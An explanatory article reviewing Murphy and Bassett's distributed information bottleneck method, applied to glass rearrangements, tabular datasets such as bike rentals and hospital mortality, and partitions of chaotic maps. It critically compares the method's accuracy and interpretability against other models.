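Murphy and Bassett used data from these simulations. Each glass is a flat sheet of 10,000 particles, either small (type A) or large (type B), with no thermal motion. The program shears the sheet by a thousandth of a percent, lets the particles settle, and repeats. A drop in stress marks a rearrangement. Just before the drop, the sheet's resistance to one pattern of collective motion falls to zero, and the particle that moves most in that pattern counts as the trigger.

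Richard and colleagues prepared two kinds of glass. They cooled one gradually from just above the glass transition temperature to about a tenth of it, and made the other by instantly freezing a liquid from nearly ten times that temperature. Rapid cooling gives a less stable glass, in which small rearrangements are frequent.

The network is trained to tell triggers from other particles. For each event with a small particle as its trigger, Murphy and Bassett picked another small particle at random from the same snapshot as a negative example. The 2022 preprint used 6,000 events, giving 12,000 examples. The 2024 paper used every available event, 7,255 for the gradually cooled glass and 10,178 for the rapidly cooled one. Both used a tenth of the examples for validation. Half the examples are triggers, so random guessing is right 50% of the time and the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit.

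### One hundred densities

The components are 100 measurements of how many particles lie at each distance from the central one. There are 50 distances for each particle type, evenly spaced from 0.5 to 4 in the 2024 version, where 1 is roughly the distance between a small and a large particle in contact. For distance r and type A, the measurement is

$$G_A(r) = \sum_{j \text{ of type A}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(R_j - r)^2}{2\delta^2}\right),$$

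where R_j is the distance to particle j and δ is half the spacing between neighbouring values of r. A particle exactly at distance r adds 1 to the sum. It also adds 0.14 to the measurements on either side and almost nothing to the rest. Neighbouring measurements therefore overlap slightly, and none of them records direction.

The radial distribution function is the density at each distance from a particle, averaged over the whole glass. It has peaks where shells of neighbours usually sit and troughs between the shells.

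Physicists had already used such measurements with a support vector machine, a method that separates two groups with a weighted sum. *Roadmap on machine learning glassy dynamics* (2023) traces this approach to work by Cubuk and colleagues in 2015, and also covers later methods such as graph neural networks. The weighted sum is a particle's softness (which has nothing to do with soft compression):

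$$S = \sum_n w_n G_n + b.$$

A positive S marks a particle as likely to rearrange. Schoenholz (2017), in *Combining Machine Learning and Physics to Understand Glassy Systems*, reports that the softest particles in a simulated liquid were nearly a hundred times as likely to rearrange as the hardest. The support vector machine is therefore a strong baseline for the bottleneck network, even though it can't represent interactions between measurements.

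### From one bit to twenty

A single sweep in 2024, with a bottleneck on each density, gave the accuracies in the table. The last column follows from them because, when half the answers are yes, a guess with error rate e gives at least 1 − h(e) bits about the answer.

| Glass | Total information used | Accuracy | Information about the outcome, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually cooled | 1 bit | 71.8% | 0.14 bits |
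| Gradually cooled | 20 bits | 91.3% | 0.57 bits |
| Rapidly cooled | 1 bit | 69.5% | 0.11 bits |
| Rapidly cooled | 20 bits | 85.4% | 0.40 bits |

With more than about twenty bits, the network was roughly as accurate as the support vector machine, which uses all 100 densities at full precision. Murphy and Bassett chose both models' settings by validation accuracy, so both reported accuracies are probably slightly too high.

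For the gradually cooled glass, the first bit combined partial bits, mostly about the innermost low-density shell of each particle type. The distinguishability matrices showed a simple threshold for both shells. The second network could not distinguish between densities on the same side of a cutoff, and could only partly distinguish between those on opposite sides. The cutoff fell where it best separated the densities around triggers from those around other particles. Since these shells are usually almost empty, the threshold probably detects whether a particle is at an unusual distance.

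With twenty bits, most densities still contributed a bit or less each. In the rapidly cooled glass, two contributed more, both densities of small particles near the centre. The message about the first high-density shell had several soft thresholds, spaced so that it in effect encoded the number of particles in the shell, although the encoder was given no information that the density came from a whole number of particles.

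The gap in accuracy between the two glasses is 2.3 percentage points at one bit, which could be chance with validation sets of about 1,450 and 2,040 examples. At twenty bits it is 5.9 points, which is far too large to be chance. In 2022, Murphy and Bassett also found that accuracy was lower for the rapidly cooled glass and fell faster as the bottlenecks tightened. They concluded that the relationship between structure and rearrangement is simpler in the gradually cooled glass.

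Another possible reason is that the negative examples are less clear-cut after rapid cooling. Richard and colleagues point out that when much of a glass is weak, it is hard to predict which weak region will fail first. A particle chosen at random from such a glass may be in a region that would have failed slightly later. Richard and colleagues trained support vector machines on a different task, separating particles that moved more than all their neighbours from those that moved less. The gap there was only two points (93.5% for gradual cooling and 91.5% for rapid cooling). This suggests that the choice of negatives contributes to the larger gap, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

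An accuracy of 91.3% also doesn't mean the network can locate a trigger. Each simulated glass has about 5,500 small particles. If the network is wrong equally often on triggers and on other particles, it would wrongly flag nearly 500 particles for every real trigger. Richard and colleagues found that a deep network did better than the support vector machine on their training task but was worse at picking out the trigger.

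### Peaks or troughs

Murphy and Bassett's 2022 result appeared to contradict earlier work. *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids* (Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues, 2015) had found that the most important measurements were the densities at the first peaks of the radial distribution functions. Those two densities alone predicted rearrangements with 77% accuracy, and particles with more neighbours at the peaks were more stable. In the 2022 sweep, the few measurements needed for more than 80% accuracy were in the troughs.

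Schoenholz and colleagues studied a three-dimensional liquid with thermal motion and no shear, and their negative examples were particles that had not rearranged for a long time. Murphy and Bassett instead studied a two-dimensional sheared glass without thermal motion, and chose their negative examples at random.

The bottleneck also measures importance differently. It favours measurements that improve the prediction most per bit, and a trough can take few bits to describe. If a trough contains a particle in one neighbourhood out of five, reporting whether it does takes 0.72 bits. If the shell at a peak contains four, five or six particles with equal probability, reporting the exact count takes 1.58 bits. A tight bottleneck could therefore select the trough even if the full count at the peak would give a better prediction. The information from the trough and the peak also overlaps, because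 a particle in a trough may be one that is missing from a nearby shell.

The 2024 results fit this explanation fairly well. The innermost troughs still came first in both glasses. As the total information grew, the added information often came from peaks for small particles and from troughs for large ones. The particle-counting message was about a peak and used more than one bit. Whether peaks or troughs matter most therefore depends partly on how much information the network is allowed to use.

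### Comparison with weights and Shapley values

In the supplement to the 2024 paper, Murphy and Bassett compared the allocation with two other rankings of the 100 densities. One ranked them by the size of their weights in the support vector machine. The other ranked them by Shapley value, a density's average contribution to predictive information, estimated by sampling for an ordinary neural network. They report that the rankings generally agree about which distances matter most, but they did not quantify the agreement.

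This is useful support because the three rankings come from different models. But they all use the same densities, so they miss anything those measurements leave out. Support vector weights show whether a higher density makes a rearrangement more or less likely, which an allocation doesn't. However, when neighbouring measurements overlap, a model can divide a weight among them in many ways, so one weight is hard to interpret alone. Schoenholz found that spacing the distances out to reduce this overlap usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

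Neither rival ranking identifies the best combinations of densities or shows which values within a density matter. Murphy and Bassett note that finding the best combinations previously required training millions of support vector machines on different subsets. With 100 densities, even four-density subsets number 3.9 million. The sweep, including the information estimates, took several hours on one graphics card.

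### Why one measurement is not one bit

In the gradually cooled glass, the 2022 sweep paused at an approximation that used only the density of large particles in the first trough and was right nearly 85% of the time. The rapidly cooled glass had no equivalent. The 2024 sweep of the gradually cooled glass reached only 71.8% accuracy with a total of one bit.

These figures measure simplicity differently. A density varies continuously, so no finite number of bits is enough to specify it exactly. Even reporting which of ten equally likely intervals it falls in takes 3.3 bits. But a single bit can combine a little information from each of several densities, as it did in 2024. An approximation with one component can therefore use more information than one with several.

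This doesn't fully explain the gap, though. If the network sees only one density, its yes-or-no answer depends only on that density. An encoder could work out the answer before the bottleneck and send it in at most one bit. So if one density is enough for 85% accuracy, one bit about it is too, and 71.8% is well below what one bit can achieve.

The KL penalty may be responsible, since it favours several partial messages over one sharp threshold, and the 2024 network spread its first bit over several densities. The 2022 approximation may also have used a little information from other densities whose penalties were too small to count. The two analyses also used slightly different distances and numbers of events. Trying every cutoff on each of the 100 densities would show how accurate a single sharp bit can be, and would take very little computing.

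### When the unrestricted network is the worse model

At the start of the 2022 sweep, the network overfit, as mentioned earlier, fitting the training examples almost perfectly but making large errors on new ones. As tighter bottlenecks narrowed that gap, accuracy on the 1,200 validation examples rose to about that of the support vector machine. The network then discarded most of the 100 densities while losing only a few percentage points of accuracy.

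Murphy and Bassett suggest that the information penalty discourages the network from keeping details specific to individual training examples. A hundred precise densities identify a neighbourhood uniquely, so a flexible network can memorise its answer instead of learning a rule. Memorising is still possible with a tight bottleneck, since 13.4 bits are enough to give each of the 10,800 training examples its own label. But it requires the encoders to separate very similar densities, and each such distinction helps with only a few examples. A coarse threshold that helps with thousands of examples remains worthwhile at a much higher β.

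In a sweep, a tighter bottleneck also comes with longer training, but that is unlikely to explain the improvement because longer training usually makes overfitting worse. Other common protections against overfitting include dropout, which switches off random units during training, and penalties on large weights. Unlike the bottleneck, which limits the information the network receives, these methods limit the function it learns. The glass experiment doesn't show whether the bottleneck works better than they do, because the comparison was with a support vector machine.

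Overfitting also makes the unrestricted network a poor reference model, because an approximation that matched it closely on new neighbourhoods would reproduce errors caused by memorisation. In the distributed information plane, overfitting makes validation performance peak at an intermediate amount of information and then get worse.

The approximation with the best validation accuracy would be a better reference for the tighter ones. The analyst would have to choose it using one set of held-out examples and measure fidelity on another, so that a lucky result on the first set did not decide the comparison.

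The support vector machine could also serve as a reference, since it was trained independently of the sweep. Murphy and Bassett compared its accuracy with the network's, but didn't compare the two models' individual predictions. As they acknowledge, the similar accuracies suggest that the relationship is nearly linear in these densities. The glass is therefore a demanding test of whether the method can find relevant information among 100 continuous inputs, but not of whether it can handle complicated interactions.

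### Describing the particles one at a time

The densities were a fortunate choice that earlier physicists had refined. To see how much the results depended on them, Murphy and Bassett reanalysed the rapidly cooled glass using the positions and types of the 50 particles nearest the centre instead.

Particles have no natural order, so the same encoder compressed each of the 50. It could not compare particles because it received only one at a time. The 50 messages then went to a transformer that ignored their order. A transformer is a network that relates each item in a set to all the others.

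To map the information used, Murphy and Bassett placed an imaginary particle at each point of a grid around the centre and calculated

$$i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p(u|x)}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(u|x)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(u|x_j)}\right].$$

Here x is the imaginary particle's position and type, u is its message, and the x_j are K = 25,600 particles from real neighbourhoods. The value is high when the message differs from the messages that particles usually produce. Its average over real particles is the lower bound on mutual information described earlier.

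For an approximation that used 66 bits in total, or about 1.3 per particle, the map consisted of rings, with the highest values in the first troughs of the radial distribution functions. The messages encoded a particle's distance from the centre but almost nothing about its direction. Shear gives the glass a preferred direction, so it was not obvious beforehand that the approximation could leave direction out.

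In both descriptions, the relevant information is close to the centre, concerns distance, and singles out particles in the troughs, even though one prediction came from a simple network with 100 fixed inputs and the other from a transformer.

The agreement is weaker than it appears in the maps, for two reasons. Murphy and Bassett gave the encoder each particle's coordinates and direction, but also its precalculated distance and the logarithm of that distance, which made distance especially easy to use. The network might also have included direction if the bottleneck had been looser.

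The other reason is that the formula gives high values to rare particles. Suppose one particle in ten is in a trough, and the message indicates only whether a particle is in a trough. A particle in a trough then scores 3.3 bits, and any other particle scores 0.15. The map would show bright troughs and dark peaks, although the same yes-or-no distinction applies to both. Rarity can't explain the whole pattern, since the encoder first had to separate troughs from peaks, and the inner troughs stood out most. But particles at a dark peak can still be relevant. The density analysis of the same glass found more than one bit of useful information in the number of small particles at the first peak.

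## Tables of data: bike rentals, hospital mortality and accuracy against other models

The glass data came from a simulation, and physicists had already refined the 100 measurements. Most tables are less tidy, with columns that mix categories and numbers, overlap with one another and have missing values. In a paper for the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, Murphy and Bassett tried the method on six real tables covering bicycle rentals, wine, mouse proteins, web search results and two sets of intensive-care patients.

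None of these datasets has a known answer to check against, so the researchers also ran the method on an artificial dataset with 10,000 cases, two interventions applied at random and a yes-or-no outcome. As the bottlenecks loosened, the network first began to distinguish the values of the more important intervention, and later those of the other. The error levelled off at H(Y|X), the lowest any model can reach.

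### Bike rentals from two bits to sixteen

The Bikeshare table gives the number of bicycles rented in Washington, D.C. in each hour of 2011 and 2012. The network predicts that number from 12 inputs describing the date, time and weather. Murphy and Bassett compared approximations with totals of 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits. Each total is a KL penalty, which is an upper bound on the information the approximation uses.

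At two bits, the network used the hour to distinguish commuting periods, the middle of the night and everything else. It also used a little information from the apparent temperature (how warm the air feels) to tell hot from cold. It used no information about the season or whether it was a working day.

Two bits is not much information for all this, since identifying one hour out of 24 takes 4.6 bits. If the hours are divided into four commuting hours, six night hours and the other 14, identifying an hour's group takes 1.4 bits, which leaves only 0.6 bits for the weather.

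At four bits, the network also used whether it was a working day and distinguished the evening commute from the morning one. At eight and sixteen bits, it used nearly all the information in the hour, distinguished temperatures more finely, and separated winter from the warmer seasons.

The four-bit approximation predicted about as well as additive models, whose typical error (root mean squared) is about 100 rentals an hour. Always guessing the average gives an error of about 181, and the network's best result was 38. Murphy and Bassett say that a few bits achieve most of the full model's performance. This is fair when judged by variance explained, which is about 70% for an error of 100 and 96% for an error of 38. But the four-bit error is more than two and a half times the network's best, a difference that someone planning how many bicycles to put out would notice.

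### Why four bits can match an additive model

The additive models in this comparison received all 12 inputs at full precision. They do poorly because the effect of the hour depends on the kind of day, which a sum of separate curves cannot express.

Suppose there are 400 rentals at 8 a.m. on a working day and 100 at 8 a.m. on a day off, while at 1 p.m. there are 200 on a working day and 300 on a day off. If the four cases are equally common, the best additive model predicts 300 for a working day and 200 for a day off at either hour, so it is wrong by 100 in every case. A network that receives one bit about the hour and one about the day can get all four right.

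Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) fitted two models to real bike rental data in *NODE-GAM*: an additive model and a version with extra terms for pairs of inputs. Adding the pairs cut the error from 100.7 to 49.8. The strongest pair was the hour and whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked around 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, and between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. on other days.

So the match at four bits is better evidence that interactions matter in this table than that four bits are enough to describe it.

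### Tables that need many inputs at once

The mouse data list the levels of 77 proteins in normal mice and in mice with a condition resembling Down syndrome. The network assigns each sample to one of eight classes, which combine the type of mouse with its experimental treatment. Three bits are enough to identify the class, but Murphy and Bassett found that good predictions needed information from many proteins at the same time. Some proteins' allocation curves levelled off early, while others kept rising at different rates.

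The allocation alone is weak evidence for this, because the KL penalty favours spreading information over several components. LassoNet, a neural network that drops whole inputs, doesn't have that tendency and gives some support. *LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the network needed about 35 of the proteins for its best accuracy, but that about a fifth of the proteins, roughly 15, captured 70% of the signal, so the information is spread out but far from evenly.

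MIMIC-II is a table of 24,508 intensive-care cases from a Boston hospital, about 12% of which were fatal. The network predicts death from 17 measurements, and here too it used many of them together. The first four to contribute were the PF ratio (a measure of how well a patient's blood takes up oxygen), then age, a kidney category and bilirubin (a pigment that builds up when the liver fails).

Missing measurements affect how to interpret the PF ratio's place at the front. Chang and colleagues noticed that their model's predicted risk dropped sharply at a ratio of 332. Staff usually don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and missing values had been replaced with the average, 332. A value of 332 therefore often means that staff didn't think the test was necessary.

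Murphy and Bassett prepared their data with Chang and colleagues' code, so their table probably contains the same filled-in values. Some of the information their network used about the PF ratio may therefore be about the decision to test rather than the patient's blood. A distinguishability matrix could reveal this if it showed 332 as distinct from the values on either side. A more direct check would be to give the network a separate yes-or-no column for whether the test took place.

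### Accuracy against other models

Murphy and Bassett compared their method with five others on five of the tables. NODE, the main unrestricted method for comparison, is an ensemble of small decision trees. An ordinary decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the temperature is above 20 degrees. NODE makes the tests slightly fuzzy so that gradient descent can adjust them. Chang and colleagues' NODE-GAM restricts each tree to one input, and their NODE-GA²M restricts each to two. Like NODE-GAM, the neural additive model (NAM) allows no interactions between inputs.

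The table below includes two other common methods that Chang and colleagues tested but Murphy and Bassett left out of their table. A random forest averages many decision trees trained separately, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

In the two hospital tables, the score is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 50%. The other columns show errors, so lower is better.

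| Model | Interactions allowed | Bikeshare (error) | Wine (error) | MIMIC-II (score) | MIMIC-III (score) | Microsoft search (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | None | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 0.5908 |
| NODE-GAM | None | 100.7 | 0.71 | 83.2% | 81.4% | 0.5821 |
| NODE-GA²M | Pairs | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 0.5618 |
| LassoNet | Any | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4% | 79.4% | 0.5667 |
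| NODE | Any | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3% | 82.8% | 0.5570 |
| Random forest | Any | 42.2 | 0.61 | 85.4% | 79.5% | 0.5706 |
| XGBoost | Any | 49.2 | 0.75 | 84.4% | 81.9% | 0.5544 |
| Distributed bottleneck | Any | 38.0 | 0.62 | 84.9% | 80.2% | 0.5790 |

Murphy and Bassett write that their method becomes interpretable "without sacrificing predictive accuracy", but in the same paper they call its performance "only middling" on several of the tables, which matches the results more closely.

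The claim holds on three of the five datasets. On Bikeshare, the gap to NODE is 1.8 rentals, and NODE's results varied by 1.9 between splits of the data. On Wine and MIMIC-II, the bottleneck network had the best score among the methods Murphy and Bassett listed. The random forest did slightly better on both, but by no more than the usual variation between splits.

The results on the other two tables contradict it. On MIMIC-III, a second hospital table with 57 inputs, the bottleneck network scored 2.6 points below NODE, and both models' scores varied by less than one point between splits. It also scored below NAM and NODE-GAM, which allow no interactions. On the Microsoft data, its error was 4% higher than NODE's, and only the two additive models did worse. Results there varied by about 0.0003 between runs, so chance can't explain the gap.

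It is harder to say whether the bottlenecks caused these losses. NODE is a collection of trees, so comparing it with the bottleneck network can't separate the effect of the bottlenecks from the difference between trees and ordinary neural networks. Murphy and Bassett's table doesn't include the obvious control, which would be the same network without the noise and the penalty.

LassoNet is the closest substitute, because its hidden layers are the same size as those in the network that combines the messages. On the Microsoft data, LassoNet had the lower error, which suggests that an ordinary network of that size can do better than 0.5790 and that the bottlenecks, or the way they were trained, raised the error. On MIMIC-III, LassoNet did worse than the bottleneck network. Flexible models in general may struggle there, because the table has only about 2,700 deaths to learn from and they can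 memorise combinations of inputs, which a model that cannot represent combinations is unable to do.

The models were also tuned unevenly, which affects the comparison. For MIMIC-III, the best dropout rate was the highest of the four that Murphy and Bassett tried, so a higher one might have helped. They chose LassoNet's settings for good results along its whole series of models, which may have lowered its best score. Chang and colleagues ran the random forest with default settings apart from the number of trees, and fixed the depth of XGBoost's trees for the smaller tables. XGBoost's error on Wine is larger than that of the additive models, which looks more like a result of poor settings than a real weakness. The other models all date from 2022 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how the method compares with newer models for tabular data.

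### One score for a whole series

The table has one score per dataset for the bottleneck method, although each sweep produces a continuous series of approximations. Murphy and Bassett don't state which point in the sweep each score comes from, but they discuss the scores in terms of the loosely restricted end, where the method should affect accuracy least but also explains the least. On Bikeshare, most of the matrices become nearly diagonal as the information increases, which means the network can tell almost all values apart.

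The approximations that people can read use less information, and their accuracy has to be taken from the distributed information plane. On Bikeshare, the error is 38 at the loose end, where the bottlenecks restrict information least, and about 100 at four bits. A good score in the table does not guarantee that the approximations get worse slowly as information is reduced. For instance, if the outcome in a dataset depends on the XOR of many columns, the model could score perfectly at the loose end and have no useful approximation with less information.

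A poor score affects the whole series of approximations, because the tighter ones simplify a model that was already missing something. On MIMIC-III, an analyst could instead use NAM, which predicts better and has curves that can be read directly. The bottleneck would still show which distinctions its own network relied on, but there would be less reason to believe that those are the important ones for mortality. Matching scores don't establish fidelity either.

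### LassoNet: dropping whole inputs

LassoNet is the nearest rival in purpose, because it also produces a series of simpler models in a single run. It adds a linear prediction to that of an ordinary network, θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + g(x), and training solves

$$\min\; L + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |W_{jk}| \le M\,|\theta_j| \text{ for every } k.$$

Here L is the prediction error and W_jk is the weight from input j to unit k in the network's first layer. The penalty λ pushes the linear weights θ_j towards zero. When θ_j reaches zero, the constraint forces every first-layer weight for input j to zero, which removes the input from the model. The constant M sets how much the network can use an input relative to its linear weight. If M is zero, only the linear part remains, and the method becomes the lasso, a standard way of selecting inputs for linear models.

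Lemhadri and colleagues start with all the inputs and raise λ in small steps, as Murphy and Bassett do with β. When they tried the opposite order, starting with no inputs and adding them, the models generalised worse. This is useful evidence for sweeping the bottlenecks from loose to tight, although they used a different penalty.

They also tested whether LassoNet drops the right inputs by adding 13 columns of random noise to a table of Boston house prices with 13 real inputs. The model with the lowest test error used 13 inputs, 12 of them real. Murphy and Bassett report no such test for their real tables, though it would be simple to add.

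On Bikeshare, LassoNet's predictions improved only after it had included several whole inputs, while the bottleneck network made useful predictions from partial information about two. The two plots have different horizontal axes, so this doesn't show that the bottleneck's approximations are simpler. The hour counts as one input on LassoNet's axis but as up to 4.6 bits on the bottleneck network's.

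Which method is more useful depends on how expensive the inputs are to measure. Lemhadri and colleagues had laboratory work in mind, where measuring each protein takes money and time. If LassoNet drops 42 of the 77 proteins, nobody needs to measure those 42. An approximation that uses a tenth of a bit about each protein still requires measuring all of them, since the encoder compresses the measurements. The bottleneck is better suited to a table that already exists, when the goal is to find which differences within the columns matter.

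### What the matrices leave out

In *Neural Additive Models* (NAM), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) train one small network for each input and add up the outputs. NAM's curves show the direction of each input's effect, which a distinguishability matrix does not.

Murphy and Bassett trained 25 of these models on Bikeshare and compared the curves with their matrices. The curves and matrices agreed well for the hour of day. The curves rose and fell where the matrices separated commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day.

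The two kinds of model can easily seem to conflict on the day of the week. The bottleneck network mainly separated weekdays from the weekend, but in the additive models that Chang and colleagues fitted, Saturday had the highest effect on rentals and Sunday and Monday the lowest. Both can be right, because the additive curve shows how busy a day is on average, while the bottleneck network can also use the day to predict when the busy hours will be, and those hours differ between working days and days off. A reader who took the matrix to show average demand would wrongly conclude that Saturdays and Sundays are about equally busy.

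Murphy and Bassett warn about this kind of over-interpretation. They suggest using the bottleneck to find a smaller set of inputs and then applying a method that shows the effects of those inputs.

However, a readable curve can mislead. In Chang and colleagues' additive models, predicted rentals rose as the temperature fell below about 11°C, although people are unlikely to rent more bicycles because it is colder. The version with pairs of inputs had no such rise, and it showed an increase in summer where the additive models showed a strong decline. When a model leaves out interactions, its curves for single inputs may absorb part of the missing pattern. NAM shows the direction of each effect in the model, which is not always the direction in the world.

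For coarse approximations, a small table of average predictions may be a simpler way to recover the directions. At two bits, the Bikeshare network distinguishes about three kinds of hour and, loosely, warm from cold. An analyst could average its predictions for each of the six combinations. These averages would describe most of what that approximation does, including any interaction between hour and temperature. The table becomes impractical as the network makes more distinctions, but the matrices are also hardest to read at that stage.

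### Two columns for one temperature

Bikeshare has columns for temperature and apparent temperature, which are nearly duplicates and cause problems for both methods.

NAM's curves for them contradicted each other. Murphy and Bassett suggest that this came from interactions that an additive model can't represent. The duplication itself is another possible cause. If both columns hold nearly the same value t, then

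$$f_1(t) + f_2(t) = \big[f_1(t) + c\,t\big] + \big[f_2(t) - c\,t\big]$$

for any number c. The data determine the sum of the two curves but hardly constrain how training divides it, so one curve can slope upwards and the other downwards without any effect on the predictions. Adding the two curves together before plotting them would remove this ambiguity. If the combined curve still looked strange, interactions would be the more likely explanation.

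The bottleneck network first took information about warmth from the apparent temperature. The loss counts information twice when both columns supply it, which favours using only one of them. The reduction in bits from using one column depends on how precise the messages are. If two identical columns are normally distributed and s is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in each message, sending both messages takes log₂(1 + s) bits, while a single message that is just as useful takes ½ log₂(1 + 2s).

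| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Cost of using both columns (bits) | Cost of using one (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.40 |

Using one column instead of two saves only 4% for the faint messages in a coarse approximation. It saves 30% for detailed messages, but the network sends those when β is small and the penalty per bit is very low. The pressure to choose one column is therefore weak at both ends of the sweep, and the random starting weights could easily determine how the two columns share the information.

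The apparent temperature may have been favored over the measured temperature because it also reflects humidity and wind, and how warm the air feels could matter more to a cyclist than what a thermometer shows. The published results don't rule out chance, however. The accuracy table gives the spread of scores across repeated training, but the preprint's appendix doesn't compare the allocations or matrices from different runs.

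Measuring the overlap between inputs would at least reveal the problem. *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal et al., 2025) replaces each input's single importance score with three numbers: the information it shares with the outcome, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant. A temperature column that the bottleneck ignored should show up as informative but redundant, rather than irrelevant.

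To test the allocation directly, an analyst could repeat the sweep on Bikeshare, doing twenty runs in under an hour, then remove the apparent temperature and do the runs again. If the ordinary temperature then received the apparent temperature's share of the information and the error stayed the same, the choice between the two temperatures would mean little.

No other group seems to have published a replication of these experiments or used the method on its own tables. The applications on Murphy and Bassett's project page all come from their own research and include the glass, the pictures, a double pendulum, the wines and the hospital patients.

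## Chaotic maps and sudoku boards: turning partial information into categories

At two bits, the bike rental network separated warm from cold only loosely. Most messages are soft in this way, but describing an approximation in words requires definite categories. Murphy and Bassett converted soft messages into categories in a study of chaotic systems, where theory provides a target for judging how much information the categories lose. With Zhang, they later did the same for sudoku boards and letter sequences, which have no such target.

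### The rate at which chaos creates information

A chaotic system follows fixed rules without randomness, but small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. Predictions therefore eventually fail, however precise the first measurement was. The same growth also lets repeated crude measurements reveal finer and finer details of the starting state.

The Caltech course notes *Information and Entropy* illustrate this with the shift map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. An instrument that can tell only whether the number is below one half reads its first binary digit. Repeated readings therefore give the digits of the starting number in order, one new bit per step. An instrument that reads two digits also gains only one new bit per step after its first reading,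 because the second digit at one step is the first digit at the next.

For a measurement U that sorts states into categories, the entropy rate is the average amount of new information per step in the long run:

$$h(U) = \lim_{L\to\infty} \frac{H(U_1,\dots,U_L)}{L}.$$

The metric entropy, h_KS, is the highest entropy rate that any such measurement can reach. It depends on the system, not the instrument, and is 1 bit per step for the shift map.

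Murphy and Bassett also studied the logistic, Hénon and Ikeda maps. The logistic map turns x into rx(1 − x) and creates 0.52 bits per step when r = 3.7115. The Hénon and Ikeda maps act on points in a plane, and the Hénon map creates 0.60 bits per step.

Two categories can capture all the information that the logistic map creates, provided the cut is at x = 0.5. The states x and 1 − x lead to the same next state, so later readings can't distinguish them. The current reading must therefore show which side of 0.5 the state is on, and later readings supply the rest of the information. A measurement whose readings identify every trajectory uniquely is called a generating partition. Researchers know where to cut in one dimension, but the general problem is hard. *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports that existence proofs cover only hyperbolic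 systems.

### From a trajectory to two symbols

In *Machine-learning optimized measurements of chaotic dynamical systems via the information bottleneck* (2023), which appeared in Physical Review Letters in 2024, Murphy and Bassett used the distributed bottleneck to search for good cuts. The components are L successive states of a trajectory, and the output is one of those states, the reference state X_ref. The loss is

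$$\mathcal{L} = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{L} I(U_i;X_i) - I(U_1,\dots,U_L;X_{\text{ref}}).$$

One exact state determines the trajectory's whole future, and for the Hénon and Ikeda maps its past as well, so a single state can replace the full sequence of states. Using a single state also made training easier. Murphy and Bassett (2023) report in *Optimized measurements of chaotic dynamical systems via the information bottleneck*, the first version of the paper, that training failed when the network had to match the full sequence.

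Every state goes through the same encoder, as if one instrument took all the readings. The result of interest is therefore the encoding rule, not the information allocation.

The encoder compresses each state in two stages. The first produces the usual noisy Gaussian message. In the second, another network converts that message into two probabilities, one for symbol A and one for symbol B. During training the probabilities can take any values, such as 0.7 and 0.3, so gradient descent can adjust them smoothly. A definite choice between A and B would change abruptly and provide no useful gradient.

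Murphy and Bassett ran the sweep in the opposite direction from their earlier ones. They started with β at 10, where no information gets through, lowered it towards 0.0001, and stopped once the first stage carried more than one bit, the most two symbols can hold. They also squared the KL penalty, the remedy Kolchinsky and colleagues had proposed, so that the sweep would pass through low amounts of information gradually.

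After training, Murphy and Bassett hardened the assignments in a single step, giving each state the symbol with the higher probability. But the first stage adds noise, so a state near the border could become A on one pass and B on the next. To prevent this, they drew a fixed set of noise values, found the symbol each one produced for a given state, and used the majority choice. The result is a deterministic two-colour map of the states.

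### Ninety-nine per cent of the target

To score a colouring, Murphy and Bassett converted long trajectories into strings of As and Bs and measured how far a compression program could shrink them. A string with regularities compresses well and has a low entropy rate. They used strings of 2,000 to 2 million symbols and extrapolated to infinite length.

Training on sequences of about ten states was enough to consistently reach at least 99% of the metric entropy on all three maps. For the logistic map, a 1% shortfall is about 0.005 bits per step. Each sequence length had 20 trials, and the scores clustered tightly at the longer lengths. The scoring came after hardening, so it tests the categories themselves and not only the soft messages behind them.

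Kennel and Buhl (2002) showed with a simple counterexample in *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data* that a high entropy rate can be misleading. If one divides the states into extremely small boxes and labels each one A or B by tossing a coin, any string of realistic length looks like a series of coin tosses, with an apparent rate of one bit per step, although the labels carry no useful information about the dynamics. Here the known target offers some protection, because an apparent rate of 1 bit would be far above the logistic map's 0.52. Murphy and Bassett note that for an unfamiliar system one could estimate the metric entropy separately from data. That estimate would have to be accurate to about 1% to support an equally strict test.

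The colourings do less well on the other half of the objective, using as little information per reading as possible. For the logistic map, the known cut at 0.5 gives 0.82 bits per reading, of which 0.30 repeat what earlier readings implied. The trained network's colouring gives 0.99 bits, of which 0.47 are repetition. For the Hénon map, the established partition gives 0.91 bits and the trained one 0.94. The first version of the paper defined its goal as the coarsest generating partition. By that standard, the method came close on the Hénon map but missed on the logistic map. The stopping rule may be responsible, since the sweep continued until the first stage carried a full bit, whether or not the system required it.

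The method needs no equations of motion, but the published tests don't show that it needs little data. Pappas (2024) lists lower data requirements among its advantages over earlier approaches in *Measuring Chaos*, a news article from the University of Pennsylvania, where Murphy and Bassett worked. But Murphy and Bassett trained on a trajectory of a million noise-free states, while Kennel and Buhl had obtained a partition of the Ikeda map close to the accepted one from 2,000 points. Kennel and Buhl searched for cuts that give similar symbol strings only to states that are close together.

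### Different colourings, the same information

The Ikeda colourings looked quite different when Murphy and Bassett changed the reference state. With the fifth of twelve states as the reference, the colouring closely resembled a published partition. Other choices gave folded and interleaved regions that looked little like it.

Most of these patterns were versions of one colouring, moved forwards or backwards in time. We can colour a state by where it will be at the next step instead of where it is now. This only shifts the string of symbols by one place, so its entropy rate doesn't change.

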